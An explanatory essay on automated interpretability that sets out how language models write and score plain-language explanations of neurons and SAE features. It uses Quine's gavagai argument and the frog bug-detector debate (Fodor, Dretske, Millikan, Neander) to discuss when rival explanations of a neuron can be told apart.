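# Automated explanations of neurons and the indeterminacy of interpretation

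## How language models write and score explanations of neurons

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe in plain words what the internal parts of another respond to. These parts are most often neurons, small units that each output a single number for every piece of text the model reads. A description is usually a short phrase. For example, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the description "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" for a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another model then uses only the phrase to predict the neuron's output on new text. The description's score measures how closely the predictions match the actual outputs. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), and researchers still use both the original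 and variants that need less computation.

A description that scores highly predicts well, but it may not be the right one, because two descriptions can disagree about what a neuron does and still yield the same predictions. The cases below all raise the question of what could decide between such descriptions. Choi and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe how people already use these descriptions to search for the neurons behind a behaviour, monitor text for harmful content and edit what a model writes. If a description is wrong in a way that doesn't affect its score, people will monitor or edit something other than what they meant to.

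### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes at each position how probable every possible next token is. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how GPT models do this. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which a series of blocks then adds to. Every block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and after the last block the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

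A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. In the definition that Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers arriving at the layer and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that token:

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $w_{\text{in}}$ the neuron's input weights and $\sigma$ the non-linear function. The neuron then adds $a \cdot w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is a second vector that stays the same whatever the text. So there are two things to know about any neuron: which texts make it active, and what its activity does to the rest of the computation. Most automated explanations concern only the texts. (In many newer models a neuron's activation is the product of two such terms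 and can be strongly negative as well as positive, which is why Choi and colleagues wrote separate labels for the two signs.)

Many neurons are hard to label briefly because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Ordinary training pressure can also make neurons polysemantic. The paper illustrates this with a toy model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a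 different token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires in only one situation and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires in two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

The remedy that Bricken and colleagues and others adopted was to stop labelling neurons and label something else. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations of a whole MLP layer as a sum:

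$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

In this formula $x$ is the vector of the layer's activations, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction present. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the sum of the $f_i$, so that only a few are above zero on any one token. Each unit $i$ is an SAE feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation. From a layer of 512 neurons the Anthropic team extracted between 512 and 131,072 features, depending on the run, and judged them easier to interpret than the neurons. They left open whether a model is in some fundamental sense made of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. Explanations of features can be scored in the same way as explanations of neurons, because a feature also has one activation per token.

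The case against neurons has since weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its classic examples of polysemantic neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined neurons' contributions to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study of 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026) does not accept the stronger conclusions. The study found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Labels for neurons are nevertheless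 being produced again. Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts them, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in November 2026 that it covered 8.6 million neurons from nine models and held 1.3 million explanations from its community.

### Explain, simulate, score

Bills and colleagues' procedure uses a subject model, an explainer and a simulator. The subject model is the one under study, in their case GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each. The explainer writes an explanation of a neuron, and the simulator tests it. They used GPT-4 for both.

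First the researchers ran text from the subject model's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. According to Lee and colleagues, they used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron they then picked the five excerpts with the highest activations and gave them to the explainer as a list of tokens, each with its activation. The explainer replied with a short phrase saying what the neuron appeared to respond to. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that showing the explainer strongly activating text worked better than showing it random text.

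The simulator then receives the explanation and some new text, but none of the true activations. It predicts an activation for each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the whole numbers on this scale, weighted by the probability the simulator gave to each, rather than taking a single guess. For example, if the simulator gives a 60% probability to 9 and 40% to 8, the predicted activation is 8.6.

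The last step compares the two series of numbers. The simulation score is their Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

where $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages. The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the truth, and about 0 when they are unrelated to it. Doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the units.

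The measure can give a wrong explanation a good score. EleutherAI, a research group that has built open tools for this work, discusses a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a neuron behaves this way and each word is one token. The table compares the neuron's activations on three short phrases with the predictions of two wrong explanations.

| | don't | stop | don't | stop | won't | stop |
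|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't'" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

For the narrower explanation, "'stop' after 'don't'", the true activations average 4 and the predictions average 3. The products of the paired deviations from these averages sum to 12 + 24 + 12 + 36 + 12 − 6 = 90. The squared deviations sum to 104 for the true activations and 108 for the predictions, so the correlation is 90 / √(104 × 108), or about 0.85. The explanation scored well even though it missed one of the neuron's three activations entirely. The broader explanation, "the word 'stop'", scores higher, at about 0.96, because these six tokens contain no evidence against it.

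The score therefore depends heavily on which texts are used. Neurons are inactive most of the time, so a purely random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Researchers usually compromise with a top-and-random sample, which mixes the most strongly activating excerpts with some drawn at random. Choi and colleagues, for instance, scored each description on the 20 top excerpts from a held-out collection plus five random ones, which they included to penalise descriptions that are too broad.

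Bills and colleagues also defined a more demanding test, the ablation score. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The score is 1 if they don't change at all, and 0 if they change as much as they would with the neuron fixed at its average activation. The test takes a lot of compute, and correlation scores agreed with it reasonably well, so correlation became the measure used in practice. Another worry was that explanations might carry information only another model could decode. Atkinson and Feucht note that, in a check for this, human judges tended to prefer the explanations that scored higher.

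OpenAI published an explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, meaning that, by GPT-4's scoring, they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147 even on top-and-random samples. Scores were lower in later layers and for larger subject models. They rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. An outside audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found that even the highest-scoring explanations were far from faithful.

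These numbers are from 2023. A year later Choi and colleagues labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for under five cents each. They used a smaller simulator, trained for the task, and kept the best of 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron. On a subset that people had also labelled, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. For one neuron, four vague or mistaken candidates, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored between 0.01 and 0.28, while a fifth, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. Simulation scores can clearly be used to reject bad explanations, but it is less clear whether they can show which of two good ones is better. Feldhus and Kopf also caution that a high score may partly reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns, and not only the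 explanation.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the simulator must produce a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests that need less computation. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting its activity mainly means predicting whether it is active at all. They therefore think an explanation should work as a yes-or-no classifier.

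In detection, a model uses the explanation to predict which of a handful of short texts activate the unit. The detection score is the model's accuracy or a related statistic. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that the scoring model ranks a random activating text above a random inactive one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the version EleutherAI describes, the activating texts come from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations count as well as strong ones.

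Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The model sees texts with some tokens marked and has to say whether the marks fit the explanation. In some texts the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature was active, and in others they are picked from elsewhere in the same text. Fuzzing and detection catch different faults. An explanation that names the right word but leaves out the context it needs can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, as Paulo and colleagues point out. Detection doesn't test whether an explanation identifies the token responsible.

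Each of these scores depends on the scoring procedure as well as the explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues scored features from several SAEs while varying the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer, and the wording of the explanation one at a time. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Averages over many features stayed fairly steady, but the ten or twenty best-scoring features in one draw did not reliably overlap with the best in another. Rewording an explanation while keeping the test texts fixed changed simulation and detection scores little but shifted fuzzing scores, which suggests that fuzzing scores partly reflect phrasing. Two explanations of one neuron are therefore best compared on the same texts, and a small gap between their scores is weak evidence that one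 is better, especially in fuzzing.

### When two explanations fit equally well

Two explanations can get the same score even when the scoring is careful. In the table above, "the word 'stop'" and the correct explanation, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", lead to the same six predictions, so both score 0.96. Rival explanations are explanations of one neuron that fit the evidence gathered so far equally well. They come in three kinds, according to what it would take to tell them apart.

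Input-separable rivals predict different activations on some text, even if no one has sampled that text. The two "stop" explanations are input-separable, and they scored the same only because of the text chosen. If the words "bus stop" are added, the broad explanation predicts an activation of 9, but the neuron stays at 0. That explanation's score falls to 0.75, while the correct one's rises slightly to 0.97.

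Effect-separable rivals predict the same activations on every text but different results when someone alters the neuron. OpenAI's account of the method's limits gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might be signalling that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. Both explanations predict activity on every full stop and nowhere else, so simulation, detection and fuzzing must give them equal scores. The ablation score must also be equal, because although ablation changes the running model, it does so by substituting predicted activations, which are the same for both explanations. An intervention chosen for the purpose can separate them, for example raising the activation in the middle of a sentence and checking whether a capital letter becomes more likely.

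Paulo and colleagues built a score on this principle, called intervention scoring. They alter a feature while the subject model generates text, then give that text to a scoring model. The score measures how much more probability the scoring model assigns to the explanation when given the altered text than when given ordinary output. They describe one feature that had no simple pattern in its inputs but made the subject model produce words related to reputation.

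Inseparable rivals are explanations that agree on every activation and on the result of every intervention. Imagine a neuron that is active exactly where a text mentions a triangle and that makes the model write about triangles when someone raises its activation. We could explain it as representing closed figures with three straight sides, or as representing closed figures with three corners. The same figures fit both descriptions. Suppose also that the neuron doesn't respond to sides or corners when they are mentioned separately, so no text favours either explanation. Philosophers of language disagree about whether we can treat these as two wordings of one explanation. W. V. Quine used a rival translation of a word for "rabbit" to argue that there may be nothing for a translator to get right.

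Quine's conclusion is stronger than underdetermination, in which the evidence does not settle which explanation is true, though one of them may be. Indeterminacy means that no fact settles it, however much evidence anyone gathers. Before the neuron's response to "bus stop" was known, the choice between the two "stop" explanations was underdetermined, but there was always a fact about how the neuron would respond to those words. The full-stop neuron is in the same position until someone intervenes on it.

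Interpretation may be indeterminate only when rival explanations are inseparable, and even then this needs further argument. Someone could argue that one of two inseparable explanations is true because it is simpler, or because its concepts mark more real similarities in the world, even though no experiment on the neuron could reveal this. The eight cases below are sorted by kind of rival because a tie between input-separable rivals requires more varied text, a tie between effect-separable rivals requires interventions, and a tie between inseparable rivals requires an argument, since neither text nor interventions can settle it.

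## Quine's rabbit and the frog's bug detector

The American philosopher W. V. Quine devised the best-known example of interpretations that no observation can tell apart. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has ever learned and that is unrelated to any the linguist knows. The linguist can only observe what the speakers say and do and what is happening around them. Quine called this task radical translation. He argued that it leaves many questions about meaning open, and that these questions have no hidden answers.

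### The linguist and the rabbit

A rabbit runs past and a speaker of the language says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a provisional translation. Many other translations fit a single remark, and waiting for more remarks isn't enough to rule them out. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Speakers volunteer only one at a time, so listening alone would never show that someone who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in front of rabbits, white hens and brown goats, and note whether the speaker assents or dissents. (Which words mean yes and no is itself a guess, and the linguist may have to revise it if later work goes badly.)

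Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as a pair of sets. One contains every sensory stimulation that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence, and the other every stimulation that would prompt dissent. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if whatever would prompt the native speaker to assent to the first would prompt an English speaker to assent to the second, and likewise for dissent. In practice the linguist settles for a close match, found by ordinary induction. The linguist may get it wrong, but there is a fact about whether the stimulus meanings match. The linguist can soon rule out "White" and "Animal" as translations because they are input-separable from "Rabbit".

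The difficulty starts when the linguist turns from the sentence "Gavagai" to the word "gavagai" and asks what things it applies to. It might apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the animal, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is in view, the others are too, so a speaker would assent and dissent on the same occasions whichever of them the word applied to. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at a part and a stage of it.

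The linguist cannot settle the meaning of "gavagai" by asking the speaker, because the translation of the question is also a guess. Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot and asks, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If the speaker says yes, the word seems to apply to the whole animal, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But this assumes that a native expression in the question means "is the same as". A second linguist might translate that expression as "belongs to the same animal as". On this reading, the linguist asked whether one rabbit part belongs to the same animal as another, and the answer is again yes. If the linguists point to two different rabbits, both expect a no. Each can keep a translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translations of the small words used for counting and identifying, such as plurals, pronouns and "same".

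Quine said that he couldn't give two complete rival translations of a real language, because producing the second would be as much work as producing the first. In "Ontological Relativity" (1968) he gave a small real example from Japanese. The phrase for "five oxen" consists of a numeral, a particle called a classifier that goes with animals, and a noun. We can attach the classifier to the numeral, so that together they form a special "five" for counting animals and the noun means "ox". Or we can attach it to the noun, as in "five head of cattle", so that the noun is a mass term like "cattle" and the classifier divides the mass into animals. The whole phrase means the same thing under both readings, even though the noun's meaning differs. Quine added that the problem also arises within our own language. With enough adjustments to how we interpret our neighbour's other words, we could take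 their word "rabbit" to apply to rabbit stages.

He called this result the inscrutability of reference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine meant the reference is indeterminate, not that the linguist is unable to discover it. Working linguists choose "rabbit" anyway because they assume people will have a short word for something so conspicuous. Quine had no objection to using this assumption as a working rule, as long as nobody mistook it for a law of how people speak.

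### Chomsky's and Evans's replies

Noam Chomsky replied in 1968 that Quine's problem arises in every science, not just in the study of language. Every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and physicists could always construct a rival theory that fits the same observations, but they don't conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Chomsky thought that translation was underdetermined in the same way, and that Quine was wrong to infer that it was indeterminate.

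Quine (1968), in *Replies*, accepted that translation is underdetermined in the way that physics is, but argued that its indeterminacy is an additional problem. If we adopted one physical theory as true and knew what Quine called "the whole truth about nature", including the past, the future and whatever nobody can observe, we would have no choice left to make between physical theories. Yet the rival translations of "gavagai" would both still be available, because they never disagreed about a physical fact.

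The argument works only if the physical facts are compatible with both translations. Quine thought they were because he took the relevant facts to be about what speakers are disposed to say. Someone who thinks the workings of the speaker's brain also bear on meaning can accept Quine's test and expect a different result. Robert Kirk found a similar gap in a second argument of Quine's, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out. That argument starts from two theories of the world that fit all possible observations equally well, and concludes that a translator could attribute either of them to a speaker. Kirk objected that it must either assume what the rabbit example was supposed to show or fail to establish that there is no fact of the matter.

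Gareth Evans argued in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that a theory of meaning has to account for how words combine. Suppose that a brown rabbit with one white foot is in view, and the linguist asks the native equivalent of "White gavagai?" The speaker dissents. If "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts, the speaker should have assented, because a white rabbit part is visible. A defender of the "part" translation could say that the word for "white" means "part of a white animal". But the speaker would assent to "White foot?" in front of the same rabbit, and that foot isn't part of a white animal. The word would then have to mean one thing beside "gavagai" and another beside "foot", and further combinations might need further rules. Evans thought that a theory of meaning should explain how people understand new combinations, and a growing list of special rules explains this badly.

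Quine's reply to the question about sameness can be extended to this case, since a translator can always compensate by translating other expressions differently. Jerry Fodor developed objections similar to Evans's, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard sided with Quine, arguing that an odd translation may still fit everything the speaker does. Robert Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, complained that nobody in this dispute had set out the odd interpretations in detail, and constructed them for fragments of English. Evans's objection makes the rival translations more complicated but doesn't refute them. We would need a further principle to conclude that a needlessly complicated translation is false, such as the one David Lewis later proposed about natural concepts, and the speaker's behaviour can't supply it.

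### Why simulation scores tie

Simulation scoring resembles the linguist's first test in that an interpretation passes if two patterns of response match. The linguist checks whether the speaker assents to "Gavagai?" in the situations where an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit?" The scoring procedure checks whether a neuron is active on the tokens where a simulator, given the explanation "mentions of rabbits", predicts activity. The neuron's activations correspond to a stimulus meaning, except that they come in degrees.

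We can state the resulting tie exactly. Let $a(x)$ be the neuron's true activations on a text $x$, and let $S(E, x)$ be the activations that the simulator predicts for $x$ after reading explanation $E$. Over a sample of texts $X$, the simulation score is

$$\text{score}(E) = \operatorname{corr}\big(a(X),\, S(E, X)\big)$$

The explanation appears only inside $S(E, X)$. So if two explanations lead to the same predictions on every text in the sample,

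$$S(E_1, x) = S(E_2, x)\ \text{for all } x \in X \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{score}(E_1) = \text{score}(E_2)$$

This holds for any $a$, so the explanations get the same score whatever the neuron does, whether that score is 0.95 or 0.1. They would also tie under any other measure of fit between predictions and activations. A larger sample breaks the tie only if it includes a text on which the simulator's predictions differ, and for some pairs of explanations there may be no such text. The two explanations of the triangle neuron, by sides and by corners, should be such a pair if the simulator applies geometry correctly.

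Conversely, two explanations can apply to exactly the same tokens and still get different scores, because simulators are language models and may react to wording. Suppose a neuron is active only on "Saturday" and "Sunday". It could be explained as "the words 'Saturday' and 'Sunday'" or as "the names of the two days between Friday and Monday". Given the second explanation, a weak simulator might predict some activity on "Friday" because that word appears in it.

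| | open | Friday | and | Saturday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | |
| Predicted from "the words 'Saturday' and 'Sunday'" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Predicted from "the names of the two days between Friday and Monday" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0.78 |

For the second explanation, the products of the paired deviations from the averages sum to 42, and the squared deviations sum to 48 and 60.75, so the correlation is 42 / √(48 × 60.75), or 0.78. The gap of 0.22 is entirely due to the simulator, because the two explanations imply the same thing about the neuron.

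Van der Ben and colleagues' rewording test suggests that this is a bigger problem for fuzzing than for simulation. Even so, a difference in score is evidence about the neuron only if the explanations, properly understood, apply to different texts. One way to check whether the difference comes from the wording is to score several paraphrases of each explanation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

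Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, likens engineers who study a neural network to Quine's linguist, and argues that the network itself faces the same problem. If every photograph of a wolf in the training data also shows snow, an image classifier may learn "wolf" as a label for snow. "Wolf" and "snow" are input-separable, although the training data never separated them. A picture of a wolf on grass, or of an empty snowfield, would show which of the two the classifier had learned. Quine's example is harder because no picture separates "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part".

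That harder problem probably does not arise for a single neuron. A neuron does not assent to anything or form sentences. Quine distinguished the sentence "Gavagai" from the term "gavagai" and connected the indeterminacy with the term, since only a term divides the world into countable things. A neuron's activation is more like the sentence. It goes up or down for a piece of text, and it has nothing comparable to "same" or "another" to make it an activation for one rabbit rather than for several parts of one. "It detects rabbits" and "it detects undetached rabbit parts" may then be two wordings of one modest claim rather than rival explanations.

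Evans's argument applies better to a whole network than to a single neuron, because later layers combine the outputs of many neurons. These combinations are something like the ones he relied on. We could check whether the neurons active on words for parts, such as "wheel", "handle" and "paw", are also active when the rabbit neuron is. We could also check whether later layers use the rabbit neuron as they use neurons for whole animals when the model has to count or choose a pronoun. If they did, "rabbit" would fit more simply into an account of the network than "rabbit part" would. A follower of Quine could still reinterpret the other neurons to fit "rabbit part", and the argument would then continue as it did for words.

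The larger difference is what the interpreter can observe. Quine deliberately restricted the linguist to public behaviour. In *Word and Object* he said that looking inside the speaker's head would be inappropriate even if it were feasible, because the linguist studies usage that a whole community shares, not one person's nerves. In a 1987 article, quoted in the Language Log post *Gavagai and TZQQA*, he wrote that psychologists may or may not be behaviourists but that in linguistics "one has no choice", since we all learn language from what other people observably say and do. Neither reason applies to a neuron, which doesn't learn or share a language with a community. The researcher can also read every weight in the network, set any activation to any value and run the model again.

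That access is enough to separate many rival explanations that fit the activation patterns equally well, such as the two for the full-stop neuron, but it does not automatically produce the right description. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it a paradox that we understand networks completely at the level of implementation and still don't understand what they are doing as systems. Quine's imaginary test also granted us every physical fact. Intervention is therefore a reply to the version of his argument that rests on behaviour alone, but someone who thinks that two interpretations agree on all the physical facts will not expect an intervention to show which is right.

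One objection to Quine does not apply to neurons in a language model. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock objected that if meaning is indeterminate, people do not know what they themselves mean, which seems absurd. But nobody has first-person knowledge of what a neuron means, so we give up less by accepting indeterminacy about neurons than about our own words.

### The frog's bug detector

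Quine's linguist also has to deal with speakers who assent when there is no rabbit. Quine imagined an insect, the rabbit-fly, that hovers near rabbits. Speakers who see the fly beside a vague movement in the grass assent to "Gavagai?", but the linguist, who knows nothing about the fly, would not. Perhaps "gavagai" means "rabbit" and the speakers are using background knowledge, or perhaps it means something broader and the fly is part of what makes it apply. Quine thought that no experiment could separate meaning from background knowledge here. The same question arises whenever a neuron is active on something outside its label. The activity might be a mistake, or the label might be too narrow.

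Philosophers have discussed this question largely through the example of the frog. In "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959), Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of its eye. One type of fibre responded best to a small dark object that entered its part of the visual field and moved around there. It did not respond to changes in the general lighting. Nor did it respond when the researchers moved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

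The experiment carefully tested inputs that would distinguish one explanation from another, and it ruled out several, including "anything dark" and "anything that moves". At least three remained: the cell might represent flies, small dark moving things, or frog food. These mostly coincide around a pond, but they can be separated in a laboratory. Frogs will snap at a small pellet if it moves in the right way, and the cell fires at it, although the pellet is neither a fly nor food.

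Judged by simulation score, "small dark moving thing" is the best of the three explanations, because only it predicts the response to the pellet. But someone who favours "fly" can reply that the frog was fooled. When a person mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark, we don't conclude that the word "horse" means "horse or cow". Once an explanation may treat some responses as errors, the three no longer make different predictions. Their defenders can agree on every firing of the cell, on every snap of the tongue and on what would happen if someone stimulated the cell directly. We need a theory of what makes a response an error to choose between them.

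Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate two questions that the word "feature" tends to run together: which internal item does the representing (the vehicle), and what it represents (the content). A theory of content has to explain why something represents cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Lettvin and colleagues had identified a vehicle in the frog, the cell, and people have argued about its content ever since.

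The simplest theory holds that an internal state represents whatever reliably causes it. Fodor showed that on this theory no state could ever be mistaken, because whatever caused it would become part of its content. Suppose that horses cause a certain state in someone, and so do cows on dark nights. The state would then represent "horse or cow on a dark night", and it would be correct both times. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. His solution was that the state represents horses because the link from cows depends on the link from horses. If horses stopped causing the state, cows would too, but horses would still cause it if cows stopped. For the frog, this seems to favour "small dark moving thing". Flies make the cell fire only because they are small, dark and moving, and pellets would still make it fire even if flies became large and pale.

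Fred Dretske first tried to solve the problem in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He proposed that a state's content is the information it carried while the organism was learning to use it, and that errors can occur afterwards. Fodor objected that if a cow had walked by on a dark night during the learning period, it would have triggered the state too, so the state never carried the information "horse" alone. Dretske's later theory relies on functions. A fuel gauge indicates both the amount of fuel and the current in a wire, but its function is to indicate fuel, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so. An internal state acquires such a function when learning or natural selection gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates.

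This makes error possible but doesn't always settle the content. If nearly every small dark moving thing in the pond was an edible insect, the frog's cell indicated small dark moving things, insects and food all at once, and selection could have favoured it for indicating any of them. Dretske saw the same difficulty in certain bacteria that follow a magnetic field down to water with little oxygen. Their internal magnets might have the function of indicating the field or the water. He suggested that content is more definite in animals that can learn new signs of the same thing. If the response keeps tracking one condition while its signs change, that condition is the best candidate for what the response represents.

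Ruth Millikan looked instead at what uses the signal. In her account, a representation's content is the condition that must hold for the systems that use the signal to do their job in the way that led selection to preserve them. The frog's tongue and stomach helped its ancestors survive when what they caught was nourishing. So the cell represents frog food, and firing at a pellet is an error even if the eye is working perfectly. Paul Pietroski (1992) objected with an imaginary species, the kimu. Its members like the colour red and climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators they have never seen and couldn't recognise. Since the climb helped their ancestors only by keeping them safe, Millikan's theory implies that the state that sends them uphill represents the absence of these predators. Pietroski found this implausible, although Millikan's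 supporters can accept it.

Karen Neander held that content should stay closer to what a detector can detect. A sensory state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. The frog's visual system has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, and doing so helped frogs eat. On this view, a healthy frog whose cell fires at a pellet has represented it correctly, even though the pellet has no food value, but a damaged frog whose cell fires at a snail has misrepresented it. Neander based her argument partly on scientific practice. Biologists explain how frogs and toads catch prey by describing the size, shape and motion to which cells respond, and they don't use the prey's food value to explain vision. A critic could reply that this leaves out the frog's mistake about the pellet, which is the error we most wanted to explain.

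### When an artificial neuron misfires

Evolution did not shape the neurons of a language model, but training did something similar. At each step the training procedure changes every weight $w$ a little in the direction that reduces the loss $L$, a measure of how badly the model predicted the next token:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. A neuron ends up with input weights that make it respond to some texts and not others because those responses improved prediction. This gives us a reason to say that the neuron has a function, and lets us distinguish that function from its by-products, as we distinguish the heart's pumping of blood from the sound it makes.

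Suppose a neuron is active on "1918" in both "the war ended in 1918" and "the crate weighed 1918 kilograms", and on similar numbers elsewhere. It also makes the model more likely to continue in the past tense. We could label it "years" or "four-digit numbers beginning with 1", which differ much as "fly" and "small dark moving thing" do. The philosophers above wrote about organisms, but we can extend their theories to this neuron.

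| Theory | What the neuron represents | Is it an error to be active on the crate's weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Four-digit numbers beginning with 1 | No, and no activity ever could be |
| Dretske | What its activity reliably indicated in training: the numbers and, if nearly all of them were years, perhaps years | Only if its function is to indicate years |
| Millikan | Years, if later layers improved the model's predictions by using the signal when the number was a year | Yes |
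| Neander | The form of the number, which it has the function of responding to | No |

Dretske's point about changing signs suggests also testing the neuron on "nineteen-eighteen" and "the year the armistice was signed". If it were active on these too, its activations would no longer have the form of the number in common. "Years" would then be a much better explanation, and the response to the crate would look more like a mistake. Williams and colleagues raise the related question of whether language models represent things in the world or only the patterns in which words occur. For this neuron, even "years" might mean only "numbers that occur where English texts put dates".

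The history that these theories appeal to is easier to study in a network than in a frog. Nobody can go back and watch the frog's ancestors hunt, but a laboratory that has kept its training data and saved copies of the model along the way can examine what the neuron contributed. One measure is the change in loss when researchers set the neuron's activation to zero:

$$\Delta L = L(\text{neuron set to } 0) - L(\text{neuron as it was})$$

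A positive $\Delta L$ means that the neuron was helping. If $\Delta L was usually positive on years and usually negative on weights throughout training, then the neuron survived because it helped with years, even though it did harm on weights. Millikan's theory would then give us grounds to call its activity on the crate a misfire. We have to use averages because a good response may increase the loss on any one text if the next word happens to be surprising.

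Neander could accept all of these measurements and still deny that the neuron misfired. On her theory, the neuron's content depends on which property it had the function of responding to. The difference in loss shows only when responding helped the model, which isn't enough to establish which kind of help determines content.

The disjunctive explanation is sometimes correct. In Bricken and colleagues' toy model, training favoured a neuron that responded to two different situations, because responding to both lowered the loss. On any theory that derives a neuron's function from its training, this neuron represents "A or B", and its activity on B is not an error. A neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts might be like this, or one of the two responses might be a misfire. We cannot tell which from a list of the texts or images that activate the neuron, but we can begin to tell if we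 know how each response affected the loss during training.

Some neurons may not have a function of this sort. Training adjusts all the weights together, so a neuron's usefulness depends on the other neurons, and some of its activity may be left over from its random starting weights, having neither helped nor harmed performance. Where training never favoured one response over another, a theory based on training gives no grounds for calling either a mistake.

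A simulation score cannot account for any of this, because it treats every activation as correct. If the sample includes enough weights, "four-digit numbers beginning with 1" will score higher than "years", whether or not the neuron was misfiring. The score measures how well an explanation describes when the neuron is active. Evidence that the neuron represents years and sometimes misfires has to come from its training and from what the rest of the network does with its output.

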